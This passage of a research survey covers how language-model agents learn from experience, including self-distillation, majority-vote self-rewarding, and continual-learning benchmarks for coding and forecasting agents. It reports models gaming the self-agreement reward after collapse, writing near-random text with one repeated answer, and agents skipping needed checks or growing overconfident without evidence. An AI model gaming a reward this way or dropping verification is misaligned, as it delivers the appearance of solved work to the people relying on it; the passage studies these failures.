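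D(π(·|x) ‖ π(·|x, c))

where x is the question, c is the expert's example, π gives the model's probabilities for possible answers, and D (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the first set of probabilities is from the second. In practice, they measured the divergence in the opposite direction, which worked better.

Ordinary fine-tuning trains the model to imitate an expert's exact words, which may differ greatly from anything it would write. In this method, the model trains on its own answers, and the teacher stays close to the model's existing style. On a test of choosing the right software tool, the model was correct 42% of the time without examples and 100% with them. With the example, its probabilities were about half as far from the original model's as a fine-tuned model's were.

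The largest reported difference between self-distillation and ordinary fine-tuning was in forgetting. When one model learned science questions, tool use and medical reasoning in turn, ordinary fine-tuning made each skill decline once training on the next began, while self-distillation preserved the earlier skills. The model also learned facts about natural disasters in 2025 more thoroughly with self-distillation, scoring 98% on indirect questions, such as which countries had needed humanitarian aid, against 80% with ordinary fine-tuning. *Learning without Overwriting* (2026), a theoretical analysis, finds little difference between the methods on a single task, which suggests that the advantage of self-distillation is mainly in retention.

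Although the model teaches itself, its source of truth is external, since an expert supplied every example. Shenfeld and colleagues leave learning from flawed examples to future work. *iSDFT* (2026) points out that the original method treats the teacher as the complete solution, so nothing in the method keeps the model from fully adopting a bad teacher's answer.

The method can train a wrong habit into the weights even when the examples are right. The teacher sometimes began its answers with "Based on the text..." because it had been given a text, and the student learned to write this too, although it had no text. Ignoring the first few words during training suppressed the phrase, but Shenfeld and colleagues call this a heuristic fix. The method also took about four times as long as ordinary fine-tuning, and a 3-billion-parameter model did not benefit because it was too weak as a teacher.

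### Majority votes as rewards

When no expert or reference answer is available, training can reward a model for agreeing with its own most common answer. Suppose a model is asked, "A shop raises a price of $100 by 20%, then cuts it by 20%. What is the new price?" The correct answer is $96, because the cut applies to $120. If the model answers $100 in 50% of attempts, $96 in 40% and $104 in 10%, training rewards every attempt that gives $100 and none that gives $96.

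He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, derive the most that one round of such training can change the majority answer's share, p:

new p = p·e^(1/β) / (p·e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

Here e is about 2.718 and β sets the strength of the penalty for departing from the previous model. If β is about 1.44, e^(1/β) is about 2, so the odds of the majority answer roughly double each round.

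| Answer | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 (wrong) | 50% | 67% | 80% | 89% | 94% |
| $96 (correct) | 40% | 27% | 16% | 9% | 5% |
| $104 (wrong) | 10% | 7% | 4% | 2% | 1% |

Real updates move the model in the same direction, but not as far. If the model had initially given $96 in 50% of its answers and $100 in 40%, the same training would have made it right 94% of the time. In the earlier model of self-graded text memory, an agent could recover because it kept producing some correct answers from its own knowledge, but here training makes those answers rarer.

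Collecting more votes doesn't help when the model favors the wrong answer. In *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) distinguish this problem from bad luck in a small sample. Suppose a question has two possible answers and the model gives the correct one 40% of the time. The correct answer wins the vote about 25% of the time with 11 attempts, but only about 2% of the time with 101. A large majority can also look reliable when it is wrong, and they conclude that a system generally can't detect this without outside information.

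### TTRL: large gains from unlabelled test questions

Majority-vote training nevertheless produced large gains. In *TTRL* (2025), Zuo, Zhang and colleagues trained models on a benchmark's questions without its answers. For each question, the model wrote 64 solutions, and those that reached the most common final answer earned a reward. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy rose from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, and from 46.7% to 83.4% on MATH-500. On graduate-level science questions, it fell slightly, from 29.1% to 27.7%.

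Some of the gain may have come from finishing answers within the token limit, since a model that runs past the limit can fail a problem it could otherwise solve. A smaller model in the same series started at 25.9% on the easiest MATH-500 problems, below its 36.3% on problems of medium difficulty. Its solutions to the easiest problems averaged 2,339 tokens, with a limit of 3,072, and training cut that average to 624.

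Zuo and colleagues also explain how training can succeed when the vote is often wrong. At the start of training on AIME, the majority answer was correct for only 37% of problems, but 92% of the rewards matched those the correct answer would have given. The model's wrong answers were so scattered that most of them differed from the wrong majority answer and correctly received no reward. In the price example, by contrast, only the 10% of attempts that answer $104 get the right reward.

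The 92% is less impressive given that the model's accuracy was 12.9%, so a rule that never gave any reward would have been right for about 87% of attempts. A more useful comparison is that the vote was right almost three times as often as a single attempt.

### How long the gains lasted

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, trained with the same kind of reward for longer and tested the model on separate competition problems. With two of their three training sets, Qwen2.5-Math-7B did about as well at its peak as when it trained on correct answers. With DAPO, a harder set of 17,398 problems, its accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps of 16 problems each, before it had trained on the whole set once, and then collapsed. Training on correct answers kept improving the model past that point. On MATH, one of the easier sets, self-training also collapsed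 after more than two passes through the problems.

After the collapse, the model wrote nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every question. This earned a perfect reward because all its attempts agreed. Training had done much more than reinforce a few common mistakes, since it had taught the model to produce matching answers without solving the problems.

Shafayat and colleagues found several ways to delay or avoid this collapse. Holding back 1% of DAPO, with its correct answers, was enough to show when to stop training. Training only on the easiest third of the problems prevented the collapse for three passes, even when they identified those problems by how strongly the model's answers agreed. Taking all the votes from the original model instead of the one being trained also kept training stable and gave similar accuracy. Fixed votes stop the model from drifting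 towards one answer for everything, but they also preserve the original model's mistakes. *Co-rewarding* (2025) also separates the reward from the model being trained and reports that this reduces collapse.

Training on the 30 AIME problems themselves did not cause a collapse. The model soon gave the same answer on every attempt at nearly every problem, so voting no longer changed its answers. The number of mistakes on those problems levelled off, but voting cannot correct a mistake that every attempt repeats.

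In the 2026 follow-up by He and colleagues, five kinds of self-generated reward, based on votes or on the model's confidence, all raised accuracy at first and later lowered it. Even with the most stable settings, training collapsed after about 1,000 steps. They also trained a small model separately on each of 25 problems, rewarding it for confidence. In 22 cases the model became more certain of its original answer, whether or not that answer was right. In the other three, its answer changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

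Training on wrong answers did not always make the model worse elsewhere. After training on six problems where the reward mostly favoured wrong answers, the model began to solve two other problems that it had failed before. But the model's confidence already favoured the right answer on those two problems, so the result shows that such gains are possible but does not establish how common they are.

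### Model collapse and the value of real data

Earlier research used the word "collapse" for a related problem. Shumailov and colleagues (2024) trained a series of generative models, each on the output of the one before. Rare material disappeared first, and later models' output became narrower and less accurate. Sampling alone can cause the loss of rare material. If 1% of documents mention a certain disease, a sample of 100 documents has a 37% chance of leaving it out, and a model trained only on that sample cannot recover it.

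Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) replied that this outcome depends on discarding the real data. When they added each generation's output to the original data instead of replacing the original data with it, the models did not collapse. The original documents still mention the disease, however many synthetic ones are added. Keeping trajectories when a model rewrites its notes has a similar advantage.

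Shafayat and colleagues do not settle how far these findings apply to reinforcement learning, where a model learns from rewards instead of imitating its earlier text. Their model still failed when trained on real questions, because the questions had no correct answers attached.

### Letting executed code vote

*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Liao, Röhrich and colleagues, 2026) adds outside evidence to the vote. A language model turns each solution into a short program and runs it. If the program's result matches the solution's answer, that solution gets extra votes. In the price example, a program that multiplies 100 by 1.2 and then by 0.8 returns 96. If each of the four correct solutions out of ten counted as three votes, $96 would beat $100 by twelve votes to five.

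This raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's score from 15.8% with ordinary voting to 20.8% on AIME 2024, and from 73.0% to 74.6% on MATH-500. The check is only partly independent, because a model writes the program. If the program copies the mistaken reasoning that the two changes cancel out, it will return 100 and the wrong answer will get extra votes.

### Context, weights or both?

Mathematics problems test a model's answers, but an agent also has to decide what to look up and check. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (Mirtaheri, Armandpour et al., November 2026) compared learning in context with learning in the model's weights on the same sequences of agent tasks. It used Qwen3.5-9B and 109 tasks in four streams. Each stream stayed in one environment: a code repository from SWE-bench Verified, AppWorld's file system, measurement experiments in ScienceWorld, or a financial database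 from BIRD-Critic. Every stream ran in five random orders.

For each task, the agent made 16 parallel attempts and could learn from them only after the benchmark's own grader had scored them. It could make further rounds of attempts at the same task to gain experience, but these did not count towards its score. The scores therefore measure how much earlier tasks helped with new ones. The feedback was external in every round.

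To learn in context, the agent kept past attempts word for word, along with their results. Two methods updated the weights. GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, makes the actions in above-average attempts more likely. SDPO, a form of self-distillation, uses a teacher that sees a successful attempt at the same task or, if there is none, the grader's feedback. The context rows below use the policy for keeping attempts that had the highest average. It kept only successful attempts and stopped adding them when the space was full.

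| What the agent learned with | Code (%) | AppWorld (%) | ScienceWorld (%) | Database (%) | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 13.4 | 57.7 | 15.6 | 28.5 | 28.8 |
| SDPO | 16.8 | 44.8 | 19.2 | 27.8 | 27.1 |
| GRPO | 21.8 | 61.3 | 31.8 | 33.1 | 37.0 |
| Context | 33.4 | 78.2 | 53.2 | 32.7 | 49.4 |
| Context and SDPO | 35.2 | 76.8 | 50.2 | 30.6 | 48.2 |
| Context and GRPO | 37.6 | 74.5 | 58.1 | 36.3 | 51.6 |

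Context gave by far the largest gain on its own. The extra 2.2 points from GRPO could be due to chance, but GRPO also raised the average under the other three context policies, by 6.3 points in one case. GRPO alone matched context on the database stream, which had about twice as many tasks as the others, so weight updates may do better over longer streams.

With past attempts in its context, the agent didn't have to look up the same code and instructions again, but it also skipped checks that the new task needed. In the database stream, it increasingly submitted its answer without running any test queries. Adding GRPO largely restored these queries, while the agent still avoided unnecessary steps elsewhere. In one AppWorld task, the agent had to split a $119 electricity bill four ways. With context alone, 10 of 16 attempts succeeded, and one of the failures asked each roommate for the wrong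 amount, $31.25. With GRPO added, all 16 succeeded, and the agent more often read back the payment requests before finishing. Mirtaheri and colleagues caution that they did not test whether the extra checks caused the gains.

Self-distillation did much worse here than in the experiments by Shenfeld and colleagues, and it lowered AppWorld success by 13 points even though the verdicts came from an external grader. Mirtaheri and colleagues suggest that the teacher's extra information may be the cause. A teacher that has already seen a working query has less need to inspect the database, and a student that copies it may learn to skip the inspection even though it hasn't seen the query. The phrase "Based on the text..." was a harmless example of the same problem.

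Reflections can also guide weight updates when the environment judges the results. *RetroAgent* (2026) adds the agent's own reflections to external rewards, and reports that training the agent to reflect better raised success on WebShop from 78.9% to 82.3%. *Experience Funnel* (2026) alternates between improving written skills and training useful ones into the weights, which worked better than doing either alone. It also allows written skills to be revised or retired based on later experience, but retiring a skill's text does not undo the training that came from it.

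## Benchmarks that replay real events in order

Mirtaheri and colleagues ran each of their task streams in five random orders. Shuffling averages out the effect of any one order, but it also removes the order in which events really happened. In a real project, a bug may exist only because of last month's change. Some benchmarks therefore keep the original order, so the agent works through past events as if they were happening now.

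### Recall tests, designed sequences and replays

Many memory tests measure recall of old conversations. In two well-known ones, LoCoMo and LongMemEval, a model answers questions about a long record of chat sessions, such as when something happened or which version of a fact is current. Xu, Li and Xu (2026), in *Delivered, Not Used*, point out that these tests do not directly assess how retrieved information guides an agent's actions. A recall test could even give the shop agent full marks for remembering that the payment test is flaky.

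In a designed task sequence, researchers write or arrange tasks so that something learned early is useful later. They control which lesson carries over and when it stops being true, but the sequence may be tidier than real work. A chronological replay takes tasks from an archive, such as a project's bug reports or a newspaper, and presents them in the order they arose. Some benchmarks combine the two approaches. *Continual Learning Bench* (2026), for example, includes 19 bug reports from two code repositories in chronological order.

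Replaying history does not by itself test learning, because a repository can evolve while the agent working on it stays the same, as the survey *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) notes. A replay therefore needs a stateless baseline, like any other test.

### What real order adds and what it costs

Replaying events in their real order exposes an agent to real concept drift, because interfaces, conventions and facts change when they actually did. It also keeps information from later events out of the agent's memory. If the agent worked on a March fix before the January bug that led to it, its notes might already contain the answer. *MemDev-Bench* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) guards against this by using a past change only if developers had finished with it before anyone proposed the fix for the later task. It also removes near-duplicates of that fix.

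In exchange, researchers lose control over the tasks. Real tasks vary in difficulty, which makes a rising success rate hard to interpret. Neighbouring tasks may share little that the agent can reuse. Past events are usually documented online, so the model may have seen the answers in training or look them up. With unrestricted web access and no memory, the coding agent that Chen and colleagues tested solved 93% of 344 tasks, often by finding the published fix. When they blocked such sources, it solved 73%.

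### Transfer and forgetting in a three-task example

*SWE-Bench-CL* (Joshi, Chowdhury and Uysal, 2025) adapts a set of measures from research on neural networks. After each new task, the agent repeats all the earlier ones. Let a(i, j) be its success rate on task j after learning from tasks 1 to i, and a(0, j) the success rate of an agent with no experience. The numbers below are invented.

| Success rate in % | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
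|---|---|---|---|
| With no experience | 40 | 30 | 50 |
| After task 1 | 80 | 50 | 50 |
| After task 2 | 90 | 70 | 40 |
| After task 3 | 60 | 80 | 70 |

With N tasks in total, the four main measures are as follows.

| Measure | Average of | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | a(N, j) over all tasks | (60 + 80 + 70) / 3 | 70% |
| Forgetting | best score on task j up to the point of learning it, minus a(N, j), for all but the last task | ((80 − 60) + (70 − 80)) / 2 | 5 points |
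| Forward transfer | a(j − 1, j) − a(0, j), for all but the first task | ((50 − 30) + (40 − 50)) / 2 | 5 points |
| Backward transfer | a(N, j) − a(j, j), for all but the last task | ((60 − 80) + (80 − 70)) / 2 | −5 points |

Forgetting and backward transfer have the same size but opposite signs here. Under this definition, they differ only if the agent scored higher on some task before learning from it than just afterwards. Many researchers instead measure forgetting from the best earlier score. Task 1 peaked at 90%, so by that measure its loss would be 30 points instead of 20, and average forgetting would be 10 points.

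The averages can hide the errors that matter most for an agent with memory. A forward transfer of 5 points looks mildly good even though it combines a lesson that helped on task 2 with one that hurt on task 3. Drift causes another problem because retesting an old task restores the old version of the code. If the agent has replaced an outdated note with one that is right for the current version, its score on the old task may fall, and the formula counts this correct update as forgetting. Full retesting also requires many attempts, 1,275 for a sequence of 50 tasks, even if the agent takes each test only once.

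Joshi and colleagues also combine learning and retention into one score. It is the harmonic mean of the average success rate right after each task (73% in the example) and 100% minus forgetting (95% in the example). The agent above would score 83%. An agent with no memory that solved every task 70% of the time would score 82%, because it has nothing to forget. So this score, too, is a poor measure of learning unless it is compared with a stateless baseline.

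### SWE-Bench-CL: 273 issues from eight projects

SWE-Bench-CL contains 273 GitHub issues, mostly bug reports, in eight sequences of 19 to 50 issues. Each sequence comes from one open-source Python project, such as Django or Matplotlib. The issues come from SWE-bench Verified, which supplies the human fix for each issue and the tests that a correct fix must pass.

Joshi and colleagues sort the issues by date but then also by difficulty, with the easiest first, because models often learn better that way. The SymPy sequence has 25 issues that would take a person under 15 minutes and 25 that would take up to an hour. If all the easy ones come first, the agent works on some later issues before earlier ones, so its notes can contain information that wasn't available when the earlier issues arose. The difficulty rule may also have affected which issues they chose, since all 50 in the Django sequence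 are easy.

The fixes have little text in common. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average similarity between two fixes was 0.11 by one measure and 0.18 by another, and only one pair exceeded 0.4 on the second. An agent therefore can't succeed by copying old fixes. But two very different fixes can still depend on the same knowledge, such as where a feature is implemented or how to run the tests. By the benchmark's count, 100 of the 273 issues have a possible dependency on another issue, meaning that the two issues' fixes change some of the same files.

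In the first runs, four models wrote fixes either with no memory or with retrieved information about issues they had already attempted. The strongest was Gemini 2.0 Flash, and the others were small open-weight models. Pass rates were generally below 8.5%, and memory made no difference or lowered them slightly. Joshi and colleagues blame much of this on the test software, which was built for the original SWE-bench and often crashed or failed silently on these tasks. The memory then filled with failed attempts, some of which may have failed only because of the software. They conclude that the results are unreliable and propose a new agent and testing framework, for which they report no scores.

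Later works have nevertheless cited SWE-Bench-CL as if it had settled more than it did. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey, lists it among the few resources that measure whether accumulated experience helps or interferes. SWE-Bench-CL defines measures for this, but its first runs gave no usable results on them. In *Learning to Commit*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) object that it relies on unsupervised self-reflection, which they say makes agents prone to self-reinforcing errors. They cite Du, who argued for this danger with a hypothetical example, and the SWE-Bench-CL runs neither confirm nor refute it.

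Li and colleagues propose showing the agent the real fix after each attempt, so that it can learn from how its own attempt differed. They tested this on a private repository, where the agent learned from 24 past changes and was tested on 7 later ones. In the best of four settings, the files the agent changed overlapped 80% with those the developers had changed, compared with 61% without the lessons. But the agent without lessons scored between 61% and 72% across the four settings, when it should have scored about the same in each, so some of that gain was probably luck. They did not test an agent that had only its own reflections, so we can't tell from this experiment whether the real fixes prevented self-reinforcing errors.

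### The trouble with SWE-bench Verified

In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons. First, engineers checked 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them (about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole benchmark). Most of the flaws were tests that reject correct fixes. Second, every leading model that OpenAI examined could reproduce some of the human fixes or details of the problem texts. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, which covers the research group's own runs of the benchmark, now carries the label "Flawed".

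In a replay, an agent that learns from test results may draw a false lesson when a faulty test rejects a correct fix. The model's training data can also include information from after the events being replayed. On one Django issue, GPT-5.2 recalled that a later release would add an option called "edit_only", which the hidden tests required but the issue did not mention. Such knowledge helps an agent with or without memory, so it does not create a false gain from memory, but it leaves less for memory to add.

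### Newer replays of repository history

Xu and colleagues ran an agent on all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks, keeping each repository's tasks in historical order but switching between repositories as a developer might. The agent used GPT-6 Luna and worked through the sequence four times with each memory system and four times without memory.

| Memory | Tasks solved (%) | Extra cost per task (%) | Entries relevant to the task (%) |
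|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.0 | – | – |
| MemGovern | 73.4 | 9 | 15 |
| Mem0, two versions | 72.7 and 72.8 | 38 | 1 |
| TencentDB Agent Memory | 72.7 | 293 | 28 |

None of the differences in success is distinguishable from chance. To find out why, Xu and colleagues had another model read the logs and judge what the agent did with each entry. Most entries were irrelevant, and the agent ignored 51 to 80% of the relevant ones. It acted on only 714, of which the judge rated 421 helpful, 16 harmful and 64 as making no difference, with the rest unclear. In one case, a stored skill sent the agent to the wrong component, but it recovered and solved the task. Like other log analyses, these judgments are weak evidence of cause.

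The result suggests that memory did little harm, but this is partly because the agent used it so little. MemGovern has a fixed library of advice drawn from human discussions and fixes on GitHub, so the agent's own errors never enter it. Some of that GitHub material overlaps with the benchmark. Mem0 writes its memories from the agent's conversation and leaves out the tool outputs, so it is more like the shop agent, which kept its conclusion but not the log.

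MemDev-Bench gives more control over what the history contains. Chen and colleagues criticise SWE-Bench-CL for ignoring whether earlier tasks are relevant to later ones. They linked 555 tasks to 4,869 earlier ones from the same repositories, and engineers checked how useful each earlier task would be. In the experiments, Claude Code with DeepSeek-V4-Flash worked through up to 35 earlier tasks, then attempted the later task with its memory frozen.

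On 133 tasks that the agent had mostly failed before, it solved 35.3% in new runs without memory and 35.3% to 42.6% with memory, depending on which of five memory systems it used. In 10% to 13% of the paired runs, the agent succeeded only with memory, and in 5% to 10% it succeeded only without memory. Even two runs without memory can differ by chance, so the gap between these two figures is a better guide to memory's effect than either figure alone. On 50 tasks that the agent usually solved, it scored 94.0% without memory. With memory, it averaged 94.9% when the history held only relevant tasks and 93.5% when unrelated tasks were mixed in, a difference of less than one task.

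Chen and colleagues then read the failed attempts at 76 tasks that the agent had solved in all three new runs without memory. Out of 3,420 attempts, they found 115 failures that memory had visibly shaped. Most often, the agent applied an old fix to the wrong component or stage, even after it had found the right file. In the rarest kind of failure, the agent kept following its memory although the current evidence contradicted it. This kind is the closest to a self-reinforcing error, and it occurred most often with the longest histories. But the memory was frozen, so these failures could not produce new notes.

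*VibeMemBench* (2026) tests whether these results might have arisen because the repositories held little worth remembering. It includes a task only if at least one lesson from the same repository's history had raised a reference agent's success rate, which left 111 tasks. When four memory systems had to find useful lessons themselves, 11 of 12 combinations of model and system failed to beat the same model without memory, though only one of those 11 was clearly worse. Even the preselected lessons raised the scores of four other models by only 1.1 to 4.5 percentage points and left a fifth unchanged, and all these differences could be due to chance. The repositories therefore did contain useful experience, but it helped less than the selection of tasks might suggest.

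### FutureSim: three months of news, one day at a time

A model's weights cannot contain events that happen after its training ends, so recent news is a good source for a replay. *FutureSim* (Goel, Chandak and colleagues, 2026) had agents forecast events from January to March 2026. A model used Al Jazeera articles to write 330 questions, such as who would become Nepal's next prime minister.

1. It starts on 24 December 2025, with all the questions open and an archive of 7.12 million news articles.
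2. The agent searches the archive and gives up to five possible answers to a question, each with a probability. It can revise a forecast until the question closes, and it can keep notes.
3. When the agent ends the day, the harness adds the next day's articles. It also reveals the correct answers to any questions that have closed, along with the agent's scores.
4. This continues until 28 March, by which time another 244,000 articles have arrived.

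Goel and colleagues built their own archive because commercial search returned information from after the cutoff date. In a trial, a search limited to dates before 31 January returned a page with the result of an Olympic race held in February.

The score for a question is

1 − Σ (p − y)²

The sum covers every answer the agent gave, plus the correct answer if the agent left it out. For each answer, p is the probability the agent gave it, and y is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if not. Suppose an agent gives the Seattle Seahawks a 55% chance of winning the Super Bowl, the Chiefs 25% and the 49ers 10%. The Seahawks won, so the agent scores 1 − 0.45² − 0.25² − 0.10² = 0.725. An agent scores 1 if it is certain of the right answer, −1 if it is certain of a wrong one, and 0 if it makes no forecast, so a negative average is worse than making no forecasts at all.

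Goel and colleagues tested GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6, DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM 5.1 and Qwen3.6 Plus, each in a standard coding harness. All five now have newer successors. GPT-5.5 did best, with its top answer correct on 25% of the questions, and it was the only model whose score was positive from the start. The three open-weight models, DeepSeek, GLM and Qwen, ended with negative scores. They did better in a custom harness that gave them more structured notes and made them update the notes daily.

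The models also differed in how often they revised their forecasts. In early trials, DeepSeek and Qwen made forecasts on the first day and then skipped ahead through the remaining days, so Goel and colleagues added instructions to keep updating. DeepSeek then revised nearly every forecast and improved greatly. GLM made the fewest updates. GPT-5.5 took about 4,000 actions per run but was often overconfident. In 27% of its wrong final forecasts, it gave the wrong answer a probability of at least 50%.

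### Did the forecasters correct their errors?

Goel and colleagues tested three models without the ability to write or read notes, and all three did worse than with notes. With notes, the agents often kept a reasonable earlier estimate when a search turned up only weak evidence. But the logs also show agents, across models, treating their own earlier reasons and lessons as established fact and then making overconfident mistakes. Goel and colleagues do not count these cases, so we don't know what share of the errors these cases make up.

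One experiment shows more directly how an agent's confidence can grow without new evidence. When no new articles arrived after the first day, GPT-5.5 kept revising its forecasts and became increasingly confident in them. It ended with a negative score and 17.9% accuracy, compared with 24.8% accuracy when the news kept coming. The missing news explains the lower accuracy but does not justify the increased confidence.

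In another experiment, every agent started with Qwen's poor first forecasts. Most improved, but all still had negative scores at the end, although GPT-5.5 and others had positive scores when they started with their own forecasts. Goel and colleagues conclude that agents fail to move away from a bad starting point, even when they can see that their scores are negative. The study's custom harness may have contributed, because its prompt told agents not to forecast a question again from scratch unless they found specific new evidence. That instruction is sensible when an agent's forecasts are good, but it also discourages agents from replacing bad ones.

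GPT-5.5 also answered each question one day before it closed, with no earlier forecast to influence it. Its accuracy was 31.2%, which amounts to about 21 more correct answers than in the full simulation. But the agent could also concentrate on one question at a time, so the gain is not all due to the missing forecasts. The score for its probabilities hardly improved.

### Feedback loops that a replay leaves out

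FutureSim's agents cannot change events. Whatever an agent predicts, the same person becomes prime minister, and the harness reveals the result. This rules out the loop in the shop, where the agent's own reruns seemed to confirm its note. It also largely rules out the hot stove effect, because an agent learns how a question turned out even if it neglects to search for news. But FutureSim can't test lessons that succeed by influencing people, such as the refunds that earned a customer-service agent high ratings. It also can't test forecasts that help to cause what they predict, such as a warning that starts a run on a bank.

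Goel and colleagues created one feedback loop by showing three copies of DeepSeek V3.2 the group's average forecast as they made their own. Their forecasts converged, even though the scoring rewarded each copy for beating the others. When copies worked separately, their forecasts drifted apart. Accuracy was about the same in both setups, so agreement among the agents did not indicate that they were right.

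Most repository replays have a similar limit, because each task starts from the code as human developers had left it. The agent's own earlier fixes disappear and only its notes carry over. Some benchmarks link the tasks more closely. *ChainSWE* (2026) joins real bug fixes that touch the same code into chains, and scores both each fix and the whole chain. In *SWE-Milestone* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026), agents build on their own code through 98 development goals from seven projects, ordered by their dependencies.

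The best agent in SWE-Milestone, using Claude Opus 4.6, scored 38%, while leading models score over 80% on isolated tasks. Agents kept adding features but broke more and more of what already worked, and early bugs spread to dependent tasks until progress stalled. These errors accumulate in the code, so deleting the agent's notes would not remove them. But they are easier to detect than a false note because a test can expose them. Deng and colleagues found that the agents that kept going longest explored the code actively and tested their changes with discipline.

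## Benchmarks built from designed task sequences

A replay contains only the lessons that arose in the historical record, and these often left little for memory to add. In a designed sequence, researchers can plant a lesson and test whether an agent discovers it, and whether the agent abandons the lesson once it is no longer true.

StreamBench (2024) turned existing datasets into a stream of questions and gave the agent feedback after each answer on whether it was right. LifelongAgentBench (2025) arranged database, operating-system and knowledge-graph tasks around named skills, such as particular SQL and Bash operations. A strong model may already have these skills, so a high score doesn't necessarily mean it learned anything during the test.

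*Continual Learning Bench*, released in June 2026, tries to avoid this by hiding facts that no model could know in advance. In each sequence, agents must start well below the maximum score, the tasks must share a structure that nobody describes to the agent, and earlier tasks must provide evidence about that structure. The paper argues that chaining tasks from existing benchmarks can't meet these requirements, because their designers meant those tasks to be independent.

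Whether the tasks have something useful in common seems to matter more than whether someone wrote them to test continual learning. One of the benchmark's own sequences consists of bug reports from SWE-bench. Mirtaheri and colleagues also took their four streams from existing benchmarks, and their agents gained a lot from earlier tasks.

### Six sequences with something to discover

*Continual Learning Bench* has 301 tasks in six sequences. The last column of the table shows how many of the 12 systems, each a combination of model and memory design, scored higher with experience than without it.

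| Sequence | Tasks | What an agent can discover | What changes along the way | Systems that gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database questions | 40 | Cryptic names, units and gaps in the data | The database migrates after question 20 | 12 |
| Bug fixing | 19 | Where the code is and how to run the tests | A second repository replaces the first | 8 |
| Radio monitoring | 90 | All the channels in use, including silent ones | More channels become active | 12 |
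| Patient survival | 20 | Traits that predict survival across five studies | Each study measures different things in a biased sample | 5 |
| Poker | 120 | The opponent's fixed strategy | The opponent changes four times | 7 |
| Furniture sales | 12 | Growth rates and the effect of prices | The visible shop and the misleading data columns | 12 |

The paper concludes that accumulated experience frequently hurts performance, but by this count experience helped in 56 of 72 cases. Many of the gains and losses are small enough to be due to chance.

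Two of the benchmark's authors reviewed each sequence. Then two or three specialists in the field judged whether it resembled real work, whether early discoveries would be useful later, and whether performance should measurably improve. Each specialist spent about two hours per round. Their approval is good evidence that the sequences contain something to learn, but not of how much a good learner would gain. Snorkel AI, which helped build the benchmark, is still working on human scores for some tasks.

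In the database sequence, for example, an agent answers questions about Amazon products and their reviews. The table "g2_reviews" holds electronics reviews, and its column "vrf" records whether the purchase was verified. Prices are in cents for electronics but in dollars for office products and musical instruments. For each question, the agent may run up to 15 exploratory queries before it answers. A correct answer scores 1 minus the fraction of those queries the agent used, and a wrong answer scores 0. An agent that needs three queries to find the right table and column scores 0.8 for a correct answer, while one that remembers them might need only one query and score 0.93.

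After question 20, the electronics table gains a new column with updated prices but keeps the old one. A query on the old column still runs, but it returns an outdated price. Another new column has values for only 70% of its rows. An agent can discover such changes by inspecting the tables again or by investigating why its answers have started to fail.

### Gain as a share of the room for improvement

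The six sequences score agents in different units, from query savings to poker winnings. To average them, the benchmark divides each gain by the most that the system could have gained:

normalised gain = (reward with experience − stateless reward) / (maximum reward − stateless reward)

All the rewards are averages per task. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 collected 22.05 points over the 40 database questions, or 0.551 per question. Starting afresh on every question, it collected 8.20, or 0.205 per question. The maximum is 1, so its normalised gain is

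(0.551 − 0.205) / (1 − 0.205) = 43.6%

This was the highest on the database sequence. Dividing by the room for improvement makes the same gain look larger when the baseline is higher. A 10-point rise counts as 50% from a baseline of 80%, but only 12.5% from a baseline of 20%.

The reward with experience usually comes from five runs, but the stateless reward comes from one. The published margins of error for gain are the same as those for reward, so they don't account for random variation in the stateless baseline.

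### Does plain context beat a memory system?

The simplest system in the comparison keeps the whole history in the context window. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, it had the highest average gain, 25.4%, and *Continual Learning Bench* concludes that plain context outperforms dedicated memory systems. The result is less clear when the systems being compared use the same model.

| Model | What the system keeps | Gain in the paper (%) | Gain on the leaderboard, November 2026 (%) |
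|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Full history | 25.4 | 24.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | History with compaction (Claude Code) | 23.9 | 24.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | The model's own notes | 18.2 | 18.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | Full history | 20.1 | 18.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | Extracted memories (Mem0) | 20.2 | 22.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | History with compaction (Codex) | 14.6 | 12.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | A playbook (ACE) | 8.6 | 7.7 |
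| GPT-5.4 | The model's own notes | 7.8 | 15.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Full history | 6.2 | 3.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | The model's own notes | 9.4 | 8.1 |

With GPT-5.4, plain context tied with Mem0 and clearly beat ACE, which cost over three times as much to run. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, notes did slightly better than the full history, but the margins of error overlap.

The *Continual Learning Bench* leaderboard now shows revised scores. With GPT-5.4, Mem0 now leads plain context on gain but still trails it on reward, which the benchmark measures from one fixed baseline for all systems. Both can be true because Mem0's own stateless runs were weaker. In the paper's figures, they scored lower than those of plain context on five sequences and the same on the sixth. The two systems should behave much alike when nothing is carried over, so some of Mem0's gain may reflect a baseline that was low by chance.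 The score for GPT-5.4 with its own notes has doubled since the paper. The leaderboard still lists the same 12 systems, and all their models now have successors.

*SCLATE* (Jung, Salekin and colleagues, 2026), a larger comparison, had a similar result. It tested ten combinations of harness and memory on seven benchmarks with ten models. Adding a memory system did not reliably beat the memory already in the harness. This baseline differs from plain context, but the result also gives little reason to expect an added memory system to help.

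These tests favor plain context because they are short. The longest sequence has 120 hands of poker, so much of the history can stay in the context window, where the agent can check an old conclusion against the evidence behind it. After months of work, the history would no longer fit, and plain context would lose this advantage.

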